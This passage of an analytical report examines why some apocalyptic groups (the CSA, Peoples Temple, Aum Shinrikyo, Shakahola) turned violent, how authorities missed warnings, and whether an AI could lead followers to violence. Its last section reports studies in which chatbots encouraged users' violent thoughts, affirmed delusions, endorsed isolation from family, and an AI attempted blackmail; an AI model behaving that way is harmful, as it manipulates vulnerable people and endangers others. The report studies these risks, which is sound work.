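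About a third of the members left. Some had sold their homes, given up their jobs and run up credit card debts to pay for shelters, and creditors wanted payment for the dried beans and cement. The shelter's fuel tanks leaked 31,000 gallons, and a judge ordered the church to stop work on the shelter. Someone shot at a convoy of members driving home from a midnight service. Nobody was hurt, and there is no report that members retaliated.

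The church kept its weapons for several more years. According to the court papers, it moved them and an armoured personnel carrier out of a bomb shelter after the Waco disaster in 1993. The tax authorities had withdrawn the church's exemption, and the church regained it in 1994 by agreeing not to own weapons or store them on its land. After Prophet's death in 2009, its leaders still kept the shelters stocked as "insurance", according to the Butler Eagle's *Doomsday sect's future in doubt without 'Mother'*.

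### The CSA's training and crimes

James Ellison, a former minister from Texas, led the CSA on 224 acres near the Arkansas–Missouri border. Like the Montana Freemen, its members followed Christian Identity. Ellison expected a race war and called the farm an ark for God's people, by which he meant white Christians. The Ozark County Times' *Forty years ago, the ATF led three-day siege* describes a community of more than 100 people in 1981, over 40 of them children. On Sundays the men practised fighting in "Silhouette City", a mock town with cardboard targets. Instructors sometimes left dead animals there to get trainees used to the sight.

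In a 1981 letter to a local newspaper, CSA members called themselves "basically a defensive-minded group". Kerry Noble, Ellison's second-in-command, told reporters that the most militant members left in late 1982 and early 1983, and that military activity then came to "a screeching halt". The Ozark County Times' *Tensions rise as white supremacists across US gather at CSA* repeats these assurances alongside court records that contradict them.

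In August 1983 Ellison and others set fire to a church in Springfield, Missouri, that had a mostly gay congregation. Two members burned a Jewish community centre in Indiana. One of them, William Thomas, later testified that Ellison had ordered them to rob a bank, but that he could not bring himself to do it and set the fire instead. That November, members tried to blow up a gas pipeline, and Richard Wayne Snell murdered a pawnshop owner he wrongly believed was Jewish. In 1984 Snell killed Louis Bryant, a Black state trooper. Noble told the press that Snell was not a member, but later reports contradict this.

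The split may have made the CSA's farm somewhat safer, but the militants who left were still dangerous. Many former members joined The Order, a neo-Nazi gang that robbed armoured cars.

### Attacks that failed or stopped

In October 1983, CSA leaders planned to destroy the Oklahoma City federal building that Timothy McVeigh bombed in 1995. The Ozark County Times' *Former CSA members detail crimes as Ellison and others go to trial* quotes Noble as saying that Ellison expected 500 deaths. When Noble asked about the children in the building's nursery, Ellison called them casualties of war. The leaders abandoned the plan after a rocket launcher that Snell was building exploded in his hands, which they took as a sign from God.

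They then decided to kill a judge, a prosecutor and an FBI agent, along with any relatives who were at home. They set out on the day after Christmas, but their van skidded on a snowy road and hit another vehicle. Ellison later testified that he told the others God did not want them to carry out the killings that day. He also said Snell had given him a floor plan of the agent's house. The agent, Jack Knox, confirmed in court that it was accurate, which is good evidence that the plot was serious.

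In June 1984 Noble offered to start the war himself, hoping to regain Ellison's favour after a quarrel. He says he drove around a park in Kansas City at midnight looking for gay men to shoot, but found nobody. The next morning he carried a bomb into a church with a gay congregation. As he watched people sing and pray, he began to think that they were no different from him, and he took the bomb away. The story depends largely on Noble's own account, and he later made public speaking about extremism part of his life. But if he had invented the story to flatter himself, he would probably have left out his search for men to shoot in the park.

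When agents searched the farm in 1985, they found machine guns, grenades and explosives. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that they also found a 30-gallon barrel of cyanide. The group had not used the cyanide.

### How the siege ended

On 19 April 1985 officers came to the gate with a warrant for Ellison's arrest on weapons charges. They had tried to arrive secretly, and the county sheriff had booked some of them into a lake resort as old fishing friends. The Ozark County Times' *Hundreds of lawmen arrive at CSA compound near Pontiac and negotiations begin* reports that the resort's owner soon phoned him to say the guests were wearing camouflage and face paint.

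*Christian Extremism as a Domestic Terror Threat*, a US Army monograph, gives the FBI's side, relying heavily on a television programme about the bureau. Danny Coulson, who led the operation, could surround the farm and negotiate, surround it and demand surrender, or attack. He chose to negotiate. Clint Van Zandt, the FBI's negotiator, thought that a group organised like an army would want to talk to a commander, so he coached Coulson to do the talking. Gene Irby, a state police sergeant, also spent hours at the gate with Noble, who called him a friend.

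At first, Noble said that Ellison had prayed and that God had told him not to surrender. The FBI's spokesman said agents would give Ellison time to pray and added, "This is not Armageddon." Some women and children came out, and the government paid for their lodging. Ellison then asked to see Robert Millar, a Christian Identity preacher from Oklahoma whose church had anointed Ellison as a king. Coulson thought this was a huge risk and violated FBI policy, but he had Millar flown in. Van Zandt told Millar that ending the siege would make him known as a peacemaker. Millar spent the night inside, and on 22 April Ellison surrendered, saying God had ordered it.

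Noble and the FBI agree that the authorities wanted to talk and that the CSA could not have won a fight. Coulson told the group that it faced men it could neither see nor fight. Noble told reporters that members could see officers posted 15 feet apart and a heavy machine gun, and that "we couldn't afford to fire a shot". The accounts differ on whether members could see the officers, but both suggest that patience worked partly because the group could tell it would lose a fight.

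Surrender also seemed likely to bring a fairly light sentence, since the original charge carried at most five years, far less than David Koresh could expect. Ellison later received 20 years for racketeering and served six, after agreeing to testify against other white supremacists. The Ozark County Times' *What happened to the CSA and its members after the raid ended* reports that no members remained on the farm by the end of 1986.

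### What may have held them back

The traits that Taylor and Struve scored do not explain why these groups never attacked, because both groups had strict rules, apocalyptic teaching and a good deal of isolation.

A defensive purpose probably helped keep the church in Montana from attacking anyone. It wanted guns to protect its shelters if society collapsed, which did not happen, and it taught members to pray against the "energies" of evil people instead of attacking them. But the Branch Davidians also armed for defence, and Aum's chemist believed that much of its activity was defensive. The CSA still called its purpose defensive while its leaders planned to kill hundreds of people, so a group's own description of its purpose is poor evidence of its intentions.

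The church could also explain why no catastrophe came in April without giving members anything to avenge. Aum had once hoped to prevent a catastrophe too, but it had set a numerical target and clearly missed it, whereas nobody could show that the church's prayers had failed. Flexible explanations do not always prevent violence, however. The leaders of the Ugandan movement had replaced failed dates before the killings, and Ellison treated each accident as a message from God and then chose another target.

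Many church members had their own homes and jobs, and they could leave when they lost faith. CSA families lived in separate cabins and trailers, and some of the men worked for local farmers and joined the volunteer fire department. These ties may have given people something to lose. Having a family was not enough to protect people, since whole families died at Jonestown and Waco. The freedom to leave with one's family seems more important, although Heaven's Gate let members leave and those who stayed still killed themselves.

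Moderates close to the leader achieved less than one might hope. When Noble raised the matter of the nursery, Ellison dismissed him. Ellison also ignored his elders when nearly all of them opposed his taking a second wife. In Montana, Prophet's husband was involved in the gun purchases. Jim Jones listened to Christine Miller's objections but did not change his mind. Millar, who was hardly a moderate, had more success with Ellison because Ellison trusted him and he could present surrender as God's will.

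Officials in both states left these groups a way to give in. Montana's sheriff was nervous and asked for federal help, and a state legislator wanted the governor to declare an emergency, but the authorities mostly used sewage rules, environmental lawsuits and taxes. They arrested Hamilton in another state, far from the shelters. Sean Prophet, Elizabeth's son, who was a board member at the time, thinks the church could have ended like Waco if either side had made a mistake. Yet for a time the FBI's negotiators also left Koresh a way to give in, and official patience did nothing to restrain Aum.

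Each of these restraints was present in at least one violent group. Several of them together may still make violence less likely, but two cases are too few to test that.

The church is a much better example of restraint than the CSA. Its members held weapons for about twenty years, through a failed prophecy and gunfire from a hostile stranger, and it agreed to give them up more than thirty years ago. The CSA's attacks failed mostly through bad luck. A faulty launcher, a slippery road and an empty park prevented three of them, and the siege may have stopped the leaders from trying again. Only Noble clearly chose not to kill. A researcher who scored the CSA as peaceful would be mistaking failed attacks for restraint, and would wrongly credit its families, elders and talk of defence with preventing violence.

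## How authorities missed the warning signs

Officials in Montana and Arkansas knew roughly what the armed groups in their states were doing. The American, Japanese and Kenyan officials responsible for dealing with Peoples Temple, Aum Shinrikyo and Paul Mackenzie's church also had warnings, some of them years old, but did much less with them. An agency can fail to gather information, to combine it with what other agencies know, or to act on it, and each failure needs a different remedy. Hiring more investigators, for example, does not help if the police are ignoring a complaint they already have.

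### Jonestown

The main account of what American officials knew is the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (1979). Three members of the committee's staff interviewed 62 people and read 902 State Department documents. Guyana did not let them question its officials, so they could say much less about what its government knew.

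Before the defector Deborah Layton Blakey flew home from Guyana in May 1978, she gave the U.S. embassy a written statement that a mass suicide was possible. Two embassy officers had helped her leave, so they could have questioned her at length. A month earlier, another defector, Yolanda Crawford, had sworn an affidavit about beatings at Jonestown, but the State Department did not circulate it properly.

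American officials visited Jonestown four times between August 1977 and November 1978, and stayed five or six hours on average. The last visit was eleven days before the deaths. The embassy told the Temple in advance who most of its interviewees would be, and Jones rehearsed them, which let him decide what the officials would hear.

On 6 June 1978 the US embassy in Guyana asked Washington for permission to approach the Guyanese government about exercising normal authority over Jonestown and making sure residents knew that Guyana's laws applied to them. The State Department refused on 26 June, saying that the request "could be construed by some as U.S. Government interference". The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Death of Representative Leo J. Ryan, People's Temple, and Jonestown* (1979) includes both cables. The ambassador had deliberately left Layton Blakey's defection out of the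 request because of the Privacy Act, which restricts access to government records about individuals. Officials in Washington later said they had refused mainly because the cable was so vague. They never asked the ambassador what had prompted it, and he did not challenge their refusal.

Embassy staff confused the Privacy Act with the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people access to government records. After learning in December 1977 that the Temple had filed 26 actions for documents about its members, they began to write less candidly about the group in case Jones read their cables. Staff of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs think Jones may have intended this. Officials also believed the Temple deserved extra protection as a religious organisation, and few knew that the Privacy Act made an exception for law enforcement.

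Authorities handled a report about guns even worse. In 1977 the US Customs Service investigated an allegation that the Temple had moved more than 170 weapons to San Francisco and perhaps on to Jonestown. Inspectors opened a shipment of crates in Miami and found nothing, but they remained suspicious enough to send their report to the State Department. Only the official there who handled Guyana read it, and there is no sign that the embassy received a copy. Customs also sent the report to Interpol, which shared it with the Guyanese police. Their commissioner reportedly showed it to one of Jones's aides, so Jones's inner circle may have known more about the investigation than the American ambassador did.

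The FBI looked into a complaint that Jones was holding people in Guyana against their will, and closed the case after finding that the complainant's relatives had travelled there voluntarily. But people who went willingly could still have been unable to leave.

Some former members were too afraid to approach officials. One wrote to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who forwarded the letter to the San Francisco district attorney's office. The Temple somehow learned of the letter, and the writer received a threatening phone call.

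The committee's staff acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight, and write that nobody they interviewed had expected violence on the scale that Ryan's party met. They say the worst anyone predicted was that someone might "get punched in the mouth". This may be true of the attack on Ryan, but the staff had interviewed Layton Blakey, who had warned of something worse.

Granting the embassy's request might not have saved anyone. Guyana's deputy prime minister sympathised with the Temple's socialism, its customs officers barely inspected the Temple's shipments, and Jones might have treated an inspection as an attack. It would have been safer for the embassy to stop giving Jones the names, and it needed nobody's permission to do that.

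### Aum Shinrikyo

Japanese police had reason to suspect Aum as soon as the Sakamoto family disappeared in November 1989. Tsutsumi Sakamoto's wallet was still in the apartment, there was no sign of robbery, and an Aum badge lay at the scene. Danzig and colleagues report that the police did not visit Aum until 16 days after the murders. By then Shoko Asahara had left for Germany with several senior members, including some of the killers.

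Aum had become a legally recognised religious corporation that August. Applicants had to show that people could join and leave freely, and Tokyo's government at first refused because parents had complained about Aum. Members then confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the government gave in. Officials did not know that six months earlier Aum's leaders had ordered the murder of Shuji Taguchi because he wanted to leave. Recognition brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. The police also had reason to be cautious because Japan's pre-war governments had persecuted new religions.

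In June 1993 about 100 people in Tokyo complained of fumes from a building linked to Aum. The authorities learned only after the subway attack that members had been trying to spread anthrax there, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

A year later, after the sarin attack in Matsumoto, police suspected a local man whose wife was among the most badly injured. He had once sold chemicals and kept some at home. They thought he had accidentally released the gas while mixing a herbicide, but nothing in his house could have produced sarin. Witnesses had seen people releasing gas from a vehicle, and investigators found traces of sarin nearby.

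Twelve days after the Matsumoto attack, a strong smell spread from Aum's compound in the village of Kamikuishiki and reportedly killed plants. Aum refused to let the police in, and they did not pursue the matter. Police scientists later found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the compound, which linked Aum to the attack. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun published the finding on 1 January 1995, but the police did not raid the compound for nearly three months. One obstacle was that Japan had no specific law against making sarin until that April.

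Another obstacle was that each Japanese prefecture has its own police force. Kanagawa police handled the Sakamoto family's disappearance, Nagano police the mysterious poisoning in Matsumoto, and Yamanashi police a complaint about a smell, while many of Aum's other crimes took place in Tokyo. In 1996 Japan changed its police law to make it easier for forces to work across prefectural borders.

In January 1995 Kyle Olson, an American weapons expert, concluded that terrorists had used the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would attack the Tokyo subway next. Olson did not name a group, but other commentators hinted at Aum. His prediction suggests that the public evidence was already alarming, although people remember one correct prediction more easily than many wrong ones.

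Governments outside Japan had mostly failed to gather information on Aum Shinrikyo. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum "weren't on our radar screen", although the group had an office in New York. An Australian court had fined two of its members over dangerous chemicals in 1993.

### What police pressure did to Aum

Japanese experts told the Senate staff that police inaction had made Aum feel invincible. That account is incomplete, because the leaders repeatedly destroyed their own weapons and equipment out of fear of the police. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the police pursued Aum weakly, but that even occasional or merely expected investigations seriously disrupted its weapons work. The investigations did not deter the leaders, who started again each time.

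One missed warning sign was a foul smell near Aum Shinrikyo's compound at Kamikuishiki, which residents reported in July 1994. Aum's leaders apparently feared that the police would find the truck they had used to spray sarin in Matsumoto, so they dismantled it, which left them without their only tested means of spraying the gas. After a newspaper reported in January 1995 that traces of sarin had been found at Kamikuishiki, they also destroyed their stocks of sarin.

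In March the police planned to raid Aum in search of a notary whom members had kidnapped and, unknown to the police, killed. Aum's leaders found out and attacked the subway two days before the planned raid. They used sarin made to replace a stronger supply they had destroyed, and the attackers released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the leaders hoped to disrupt the investigation and gain time to escape or destroy evidence.

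Police pressure on Aum helped bring on the Tokyo subway attack, but probably also made it much less deadly. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that purer sarin and better equipment could have killed tens of thousands. That estimate is probably too high, since Aum killed eight people in Matsumoto with sarin released from a truck. The most dangerous part of the police response was the delay, which left Aum's leaders free for nearly three months after they knew they were suspects. A faster search might have prevented the attack, although members still at large attempted more attacks even after the raids began.

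### Shakahola

Paul Mackenzie founded the Good News International Church on Kenya's coast. He preached against schools and medical care, and later told followers to starve themselves to meet Jesus. Police arrested him in 2017, but a court acquitted him of radicalisation charges. After another arrest in 2019, he closed his church and moved to Shakahola forest with his followers. In March 2023 police arrested him over the deaths of two children who had reportedly starved, and a court released him on bail.

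The police found the first victims in the forest on 13 April and detained him the next day, according to Africanews (2023). By 13 October, investigators had recovered 428 bodies, and one suspect had died in custody. The manslaughter charges cover deaths from January 2021 onwards, so many people had probably died before the court granted him bail in March 2023. Keeping him in custody then might have saved some lives, but the authorities had already missed better opportunities.

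Kenyan authorities had received several alerts before the discovery, so their failure to act effectively on them was a bigger problem than a lack of information. SBS's *Starvation cult 'horror'* reports that the speaker of Kenya's senate later asked how the crime could "escape the radar of our intelligence system", which assumes that nobody had gathered the information.

The Kenyan Senate's *Report of the AD-HOC Committee to Investigate the Proliferation of Religious Organizations* drew on evidence from more than 210 organisations and individuals. It recommended action against administrators and security officers who owed the victims a duty of care. Kenyans.co.ke's *11 Police Officers Face Sanctions Over Shakahola Investigations* names the county's former police commander, Jecinta Wesonga, among those the senators blamed for inaction. According to The Standard, the senators also found that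 Mackenzie had recruited through local agents, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that people who defied the order to starve were killed. If so, not all the fasts were voluntary, and the police should have been dealing with murders from the start.

Politicians focused on regulating churches. The registrar of societies struck off several, including Mackenzie's, but a church led by one of his alleged associates got a court to suspend the decision, according to the *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom*. A presidential task force proposed a new policy on religious organisations in 2024. The senators drafted a bill to make registration compulsory. Mwananchi has since accused members of parliament of abetting similar groups by failing to act.

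Compulsory registration would probably have achieved little at Shakahola, because Kenya had already registered Mackenzie's church. Japan had registered Aum too. It was already a crime to starve children, and the authorities did not need a new law on religion to investigate it.

### The trials and later deaths

In October 2026, a judge convicted Mackenzie and his co-accused of murder, rejecting their defence that the victims had fasted voluntarily. allAfrica's *Court Convicts All 29 Shakahola Accused of Murder* (2026) reports that all but one of the victims were children under 16. On 6 November Mackenzie received a 200-year sentence.

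Three more convictions followed in the last week of November. A children's court found Mackenzie guilty of five counts of child cruelty and one of assault but acquitted him of child torture, according to Inquisitr. allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026) reports that another court convicted him, his wife, Rhoda Mumbua, and his deputy, Smart Mwakalama, of terrorism offences that included radicalisation and organised crime. The third conviction was for the manslaughter of adult followers. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) quotes the magistrate as saying that Mackenzie had set "the order in which people were to die".

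PressAfrik's *Massacre de Shakahola au Kenya* (2026) describes the manslaughter verdict as the last one expected in the Shakahola case, but other proceedings continue. In 2025 investigators found more mass graves at Kwa Binzaro, in the same county. In February 2026 a court charged the group's leader, Mackenzie, who had been in custody since April 2023, over 52 more deaths. If those people died after his arrest, arresting him was not enough to stop the killing.

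The death toll is also unsettled. allAfrica's *Verdict attendu ce lundi dans le procès de Paul MacKenzie* (2026) puts it above 530, about 100 more than most reports, perhaps because its count includes later discoveries.

### False alarms

Officials can also react too strongly. In April 1995, rumours spread that Asahara had predicted a disaster for the 15th. Tokyo deployed more than 20,000 extra police in riot gear, with gas masks and bulletproof vests. Shops closed and people avoided the subway, but nothing happened that day. Suspecting Aum was reasonable, since members tried to release cyanide gas at Shinjuku Station on 5 May. A day of disruption was tolerable so soon after the sarin attack, but it would not have been if officials had repeated the alert for every rumour.

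The millennium warnings of 1999 had much less evidence behind them. That autumn the FBI sent American police chiefs a report, *Project Megiddo*, warning that militias, racist groups and apocalyptic "cults" might turn violent around the new year. The FBI admitted that it had found very few specific threats, and the date passed without a mass killing by any such group. The concern had some basis, because in December agents arrested two California militia members over a plot to blow up propane tanks. Evidence of that plot justified the arrests in a way that a belief that the world would end in 2000 would not have.

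*Globally Aum* (Reader 2012) describes a more lasting overreaction. After the subway attack, many American officials came to believe that future terrorism would be chemical or biological, indiscriminate and inspired by apocalyptic religion. The government spent heavily preparing for such attacks. A few scholars objected at the time, including David Rapoport, who argued in 1999 that conventional weapons should remain the priority. Reader thinks the new emphasis may have led agencies to neglect hijackings and bombs before the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible but hard to prove, since those attacks succeeded for many other reasons.

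### Specific signs and unusual ones

The most useful warning signs involved specific people and events that someone could check. The table lists the main ones and who outside the group knew about them.

| Sign | Group | Who knew outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| A rehearsal of mass suicide | Peoples Temple | US embassy, from May 1978 |
| Members unable to leave | Peoples Temple | Relatives, defectors and the State Department |
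| A concealed death | Aum | Apparently nobody, until after the subway attack |
| A critic's disappearance, with a badge at the scene | Aum | Police, from November 1989 |
| Traces of sarin near a compound | Aum | Police, and newspaper readers from January 1995 |
| The deaths of two children | Good News International Church | Police, by March 2023 |

Aum concealed Teruyuki Majima's death in 1988, an early step towards murder, but the police could hardly have acted unless someone told them. Officials knew about all the other signs before the worst killings, although in Kenya the warning about the two children came very late. Most of the failures were therefore in sharing information or acting on it.

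Other facts about these groups were merely unusual. Aum's members paid to drink Asahara's blood, Jones claimed to be the reincarnation of both Christ and Marx, and Mackenzie taught that the world would end in August 2023. Peaceful groups also have strange rituals and predict when the world will end. Because violence is so rare, officials who treated such rituals and beliefs as threats would mostly investigate harmless people.

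Investigating specific warning signs also makes it easier for authorities to respect religious freedom. Police can investigate a lawyer's disappearance or a child's starvation without deciding whether a group is a real church or whether its prophecies are sensible. The State Department worried about interfering with religion at Jonestown, but the embassy could have asked to speak privately to a particular resident without judging the Temple's beliefs.

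A specific allegation can be false, as the rumour of a drug laboratory at Waco was. The Jonestown investigators heard that a Peoples Temple "hit squad" was planning to kill Jim Jones's opponents, but could not confirm it. Officials can still test a specific claim before deciding whether to use force, often by simple means such as interviewing a witness away from the group or visiting without notice.

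## Whether an AI could move followers to violence or weapon-making

The leaders in all these cases were human. Millions of people now talk to AI chatbots about their private lives, and a few have planned violence with a chatbot's encouragement. None of the main studies of such users describes an AI that directed a group to violence. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers looked for harm to individuals and would probably have missed a group.

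In the best-known violent case involving a chatbot, Jaswant Singh Chail told "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, in December 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes how Sarai assured him that he was "well trained" and that the plan could work. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail was mentally ill, and he brought the plan to Sarai himself, whereas Charles Manson and Shoko Asahara chose the targets and sent followers to kill them.

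### Real conversations and simulated ones

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how chatbots respond to such users. In a "delusional spiral", a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over a long exchange. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. They wrote 28 labels for behaviors such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had an AI model apply them to every message. In a sample of 560 labels, human raters agreed with the model about 78% of the time.

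Two of the researchers read every message the model had marked as violent and confirmed 82. The chatbot encouraged the user's violent thoughts in a third of these cases and discouraged them in only a sixth. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like an error. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. These figures do not measure how often chatbots encourage violence in general, because the researchers selected people who had come to harm, and all 82 messages came from at most 19 people.

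Another user tried to found a church. The user, rather than the chatbot, took the role of prophet and wrote at length as someone who would unite figures from several religions. Moore and colleagues mention no followers.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight AI models with invented users whose delusions grew over 12 messages. They wrote eight stories in two versions each. In one version the user stated the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and in the other the user hid them behind ordinary-sounding requests. Another AI model scored the replies from 0 to 2 on how much they confirmed the delusion and how much they helped with the plan. The averages were 0.91 for confirming and 0.69 for helping. Models helped more when the user hid the plan, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never suggested that the user seek support.

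One of the stories is about founding a spiritual group. In the implicit version, the user calls the chatbot's wisdom purer than any human teaching, then asks about starting a commune and how leaders of such places have encouraged commitment. One model listed harmful tactics to avoid, including isolation from outsiders and "secret teachings", but a would-be leader could use the same list as advice. The model then drafted a membership agreement under which people would pool their property.

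Au Yeung and colleagues write that every model did badly on this version, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.03 for helping across all 16 scenarios, so it cannot have scored high on this one. Most of the others scored between 1.5 and 2. The test is also hard to judge, because monasteries pool property too, and a model that refused to help anyone start a commune would mostly turn away harmless people. All eight models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

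A larger simulation had similar results. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to turn 18 real cases of harm, three of them related to homicide, into 2,160 scenarios, then ran them on four models. An AI judge rated about 37% of the replies as making the user's situation worse. It may have misread many of them, because it saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation.

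### How far persuasion goes

A leader has to change people's minds as well as agree with them, and in experiments AI models are good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. The humans included champion debaters who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's views on British policies 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, people who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group, while people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

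The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on giving was undetectable after about four and a half months.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In one experiment, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is relevant to violent groups because Jim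 Jones and Asahara also got believers to act and seldom needed to win over opponents. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, so it would be reckless to use these results to estimate how many people would hurt someone.

Hidden persuasion changed people's views much less than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Neither experiment tested persuasion that was both open and constant, as Asahara's preaching was.

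*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI persuasion shows no sign of a real-world effect, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the models used in experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments indicate. They are probably right about elections, where a persuader has to move many people, but a violent group needs very few. Heaven's Gate lost most of its recruits and still ended in 39 deaths. Even if the average effect is close to zero, a chatbot could have changed a handful of people completely.

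### Authority

Some users already believe chatbots have the special access to truth that charismatic leaders claim. All 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues treated the chatbot as a person. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as conscious.

People may also challenge an AI less than they would challenge a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they assumed its position was fixed and saw no point in arguing. People might argue harder when more is at stake, such as when they are asked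 to hand over their savings.

An AI leader would avoid some of the problems that weakened human leaders. Followers would never see it drunk or hear it slur its words. Human leaders became distant from most members as their groups grew, but an AI could talk privately with thousands of people every day and remain equally close to all of them. It would therefore not need lieutenants who might become rivals.

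An AI prophet might also struggle to keep a movement united. A follower who dislikes an answer can start a new conversation and may get a different answer. Human prophets already have to compete with members who report their own revelations, and an AI could give each member a different set, which might split the movement into many sects.

Flattery is a bigger obstacle, because the chatbots in these studies mostly agreed with the user, and a system that agrees with everyone cannot order people to do what they do not want to do. Jones overruled residents who wanted to move to Africa, while a chatbot like those in the logs would probably have helped them plan the move. At present, chatbots are more like the aides who made excuses for Jones than like Jones himself. A human leader who consulted one might hear even less criticism than before, which is one of the dangers Thomas Robbins identified.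 A human prophet with an AI adviser, the situation in the commune test, seems a more immediate danger than an AI prophet.

### Isolation

A chatbot can encourage someone to withdraw from other people. In one test by Au Yeung and colleagues, a lonely user said that relatives had found the chat log and objected to it. The model called the user's plan to pull away from them "a brilliant and healthy strategy" and offered to help. Osler argues that chatbots are unusually seductive because people use them as both a tool for thinking and a companion. A chatbot can store a false belief, as a notebook can, and also confirm it, as a friend might.

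People may grow more dependent on an AI even when they get little from it. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* reports research by the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that showed only moderate eagerness for a relationship.

But this kind of isolation is much weaker than Jonestown's. A person alone in a bedroom with a chatbot can still leave the house, and relatives can visit. Nobody has taken the person's passport or put their children in a dormitory. To recreate those conditions, an AI would need people to run a settlement for it.

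The best evidence on how followers respond to a leader's orders from a distance comes from Peoples Temple's house in Georgetown, where nearly everyone survived after the order to die came by radio. Most followers would also receive an AI's orders remotely. By contrast, the LeBaron murders of 1988 took place long after Ervil LeBaron had died, leaving only a text, but the killers had grown up together in the feud. An AI can answer questions and change its arguments, unlike a text, but it cannot give its followers that kind of shared upbringing.

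### Shared guilt and mutual watching

Aum's first killers stayed loyal partly because each could incriminate the others. An AI could try to create the same bond by persuading people to commit small crimes and keeping their confessions. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system tried to blackmail a user by threatening to reveal his or her affair. The bond would be less equal than in Aum because the AI could not go to prison, and some followers might resent that once they were in danger.

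Written confessions are also a risk to the group. Asahara gave many of his orders aloud, and the police learned about them only when members talked. A chatbot's orders leave a record, and Krook notes that a court can require a company to preserve chat logs. A group that ran its own copy of a model could avoid the company, but the police could still seize its computers.

An AI can monitor a group's members more easily than a human leader can. To watch their members, Heaven's Gate used check partners and Peoples Temple had people write letters about each other. An AI that handled a group's messages could detect a member's doubts without informers. It could also question each person every day without getting tired.

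Pressure from other members, as well as surveillance, kept people in line. On the last day at Jonestown, the crowd did more than Jones to silence Christine Miller, and Aum's killers went along with what looked like agreement among the people around them. An AI could fake such agreement online by posing as several members at once. It is unknown whether this would have the same effect as a room full of friends, and anyone who suspected the trick could ask to meet the others.

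### Response to threat

Violent groups usually believed that someone was persecuting them, sometimes correctly. AI models can strengthen such beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. The researchers told the models to argue for or against each theory and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people whose model argued for a conspiracy reported more trust in AI than people whose model argued against it. Joseph Di Mambro had to invent evidence that the police were after him. A chatbot could produce such evidence for each follower, tailored to what that person already feared.

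An AI could also calm a group down. In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the rise in belief. David Koresh had personal reasons to resist arrest, but an AI has no body to protect and would lose nothing by advising surrender, unless the authorities would then shut it down.

### Trusted skill

AI might change this condition more than any other. Aum had to choose between secrecy and skill. An AI adviser with wide technical knowledge would reduce that conflict, because a group could ask for expert help without telling another person. A leader might also learn from it that a project was failing, which Asahara's subordinates were reluctant to tell him.

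Several things limit this advantage. Advice does not give anyone practical skill, and Aum's biological programme lacked tacit knowledge and suffered from poor decisions. A group would still need materials, money and time. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and can look for suspicious use. A model that flattered its users might also have worsened Asahara's existing problem of being told that everything was going well.

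Trusted skill is also the only condition an AI could meet without leading the group, since a violent human leader could use it purely as an expert. For weapon-making, that is more worrying than an AI prophet, because the leader, the devoted members and the motive could all exist before the group used a chatbot. None of these experiments tested how much help current models would give such a group, which is a separate question from how persuasive they are.

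### From one user to a group

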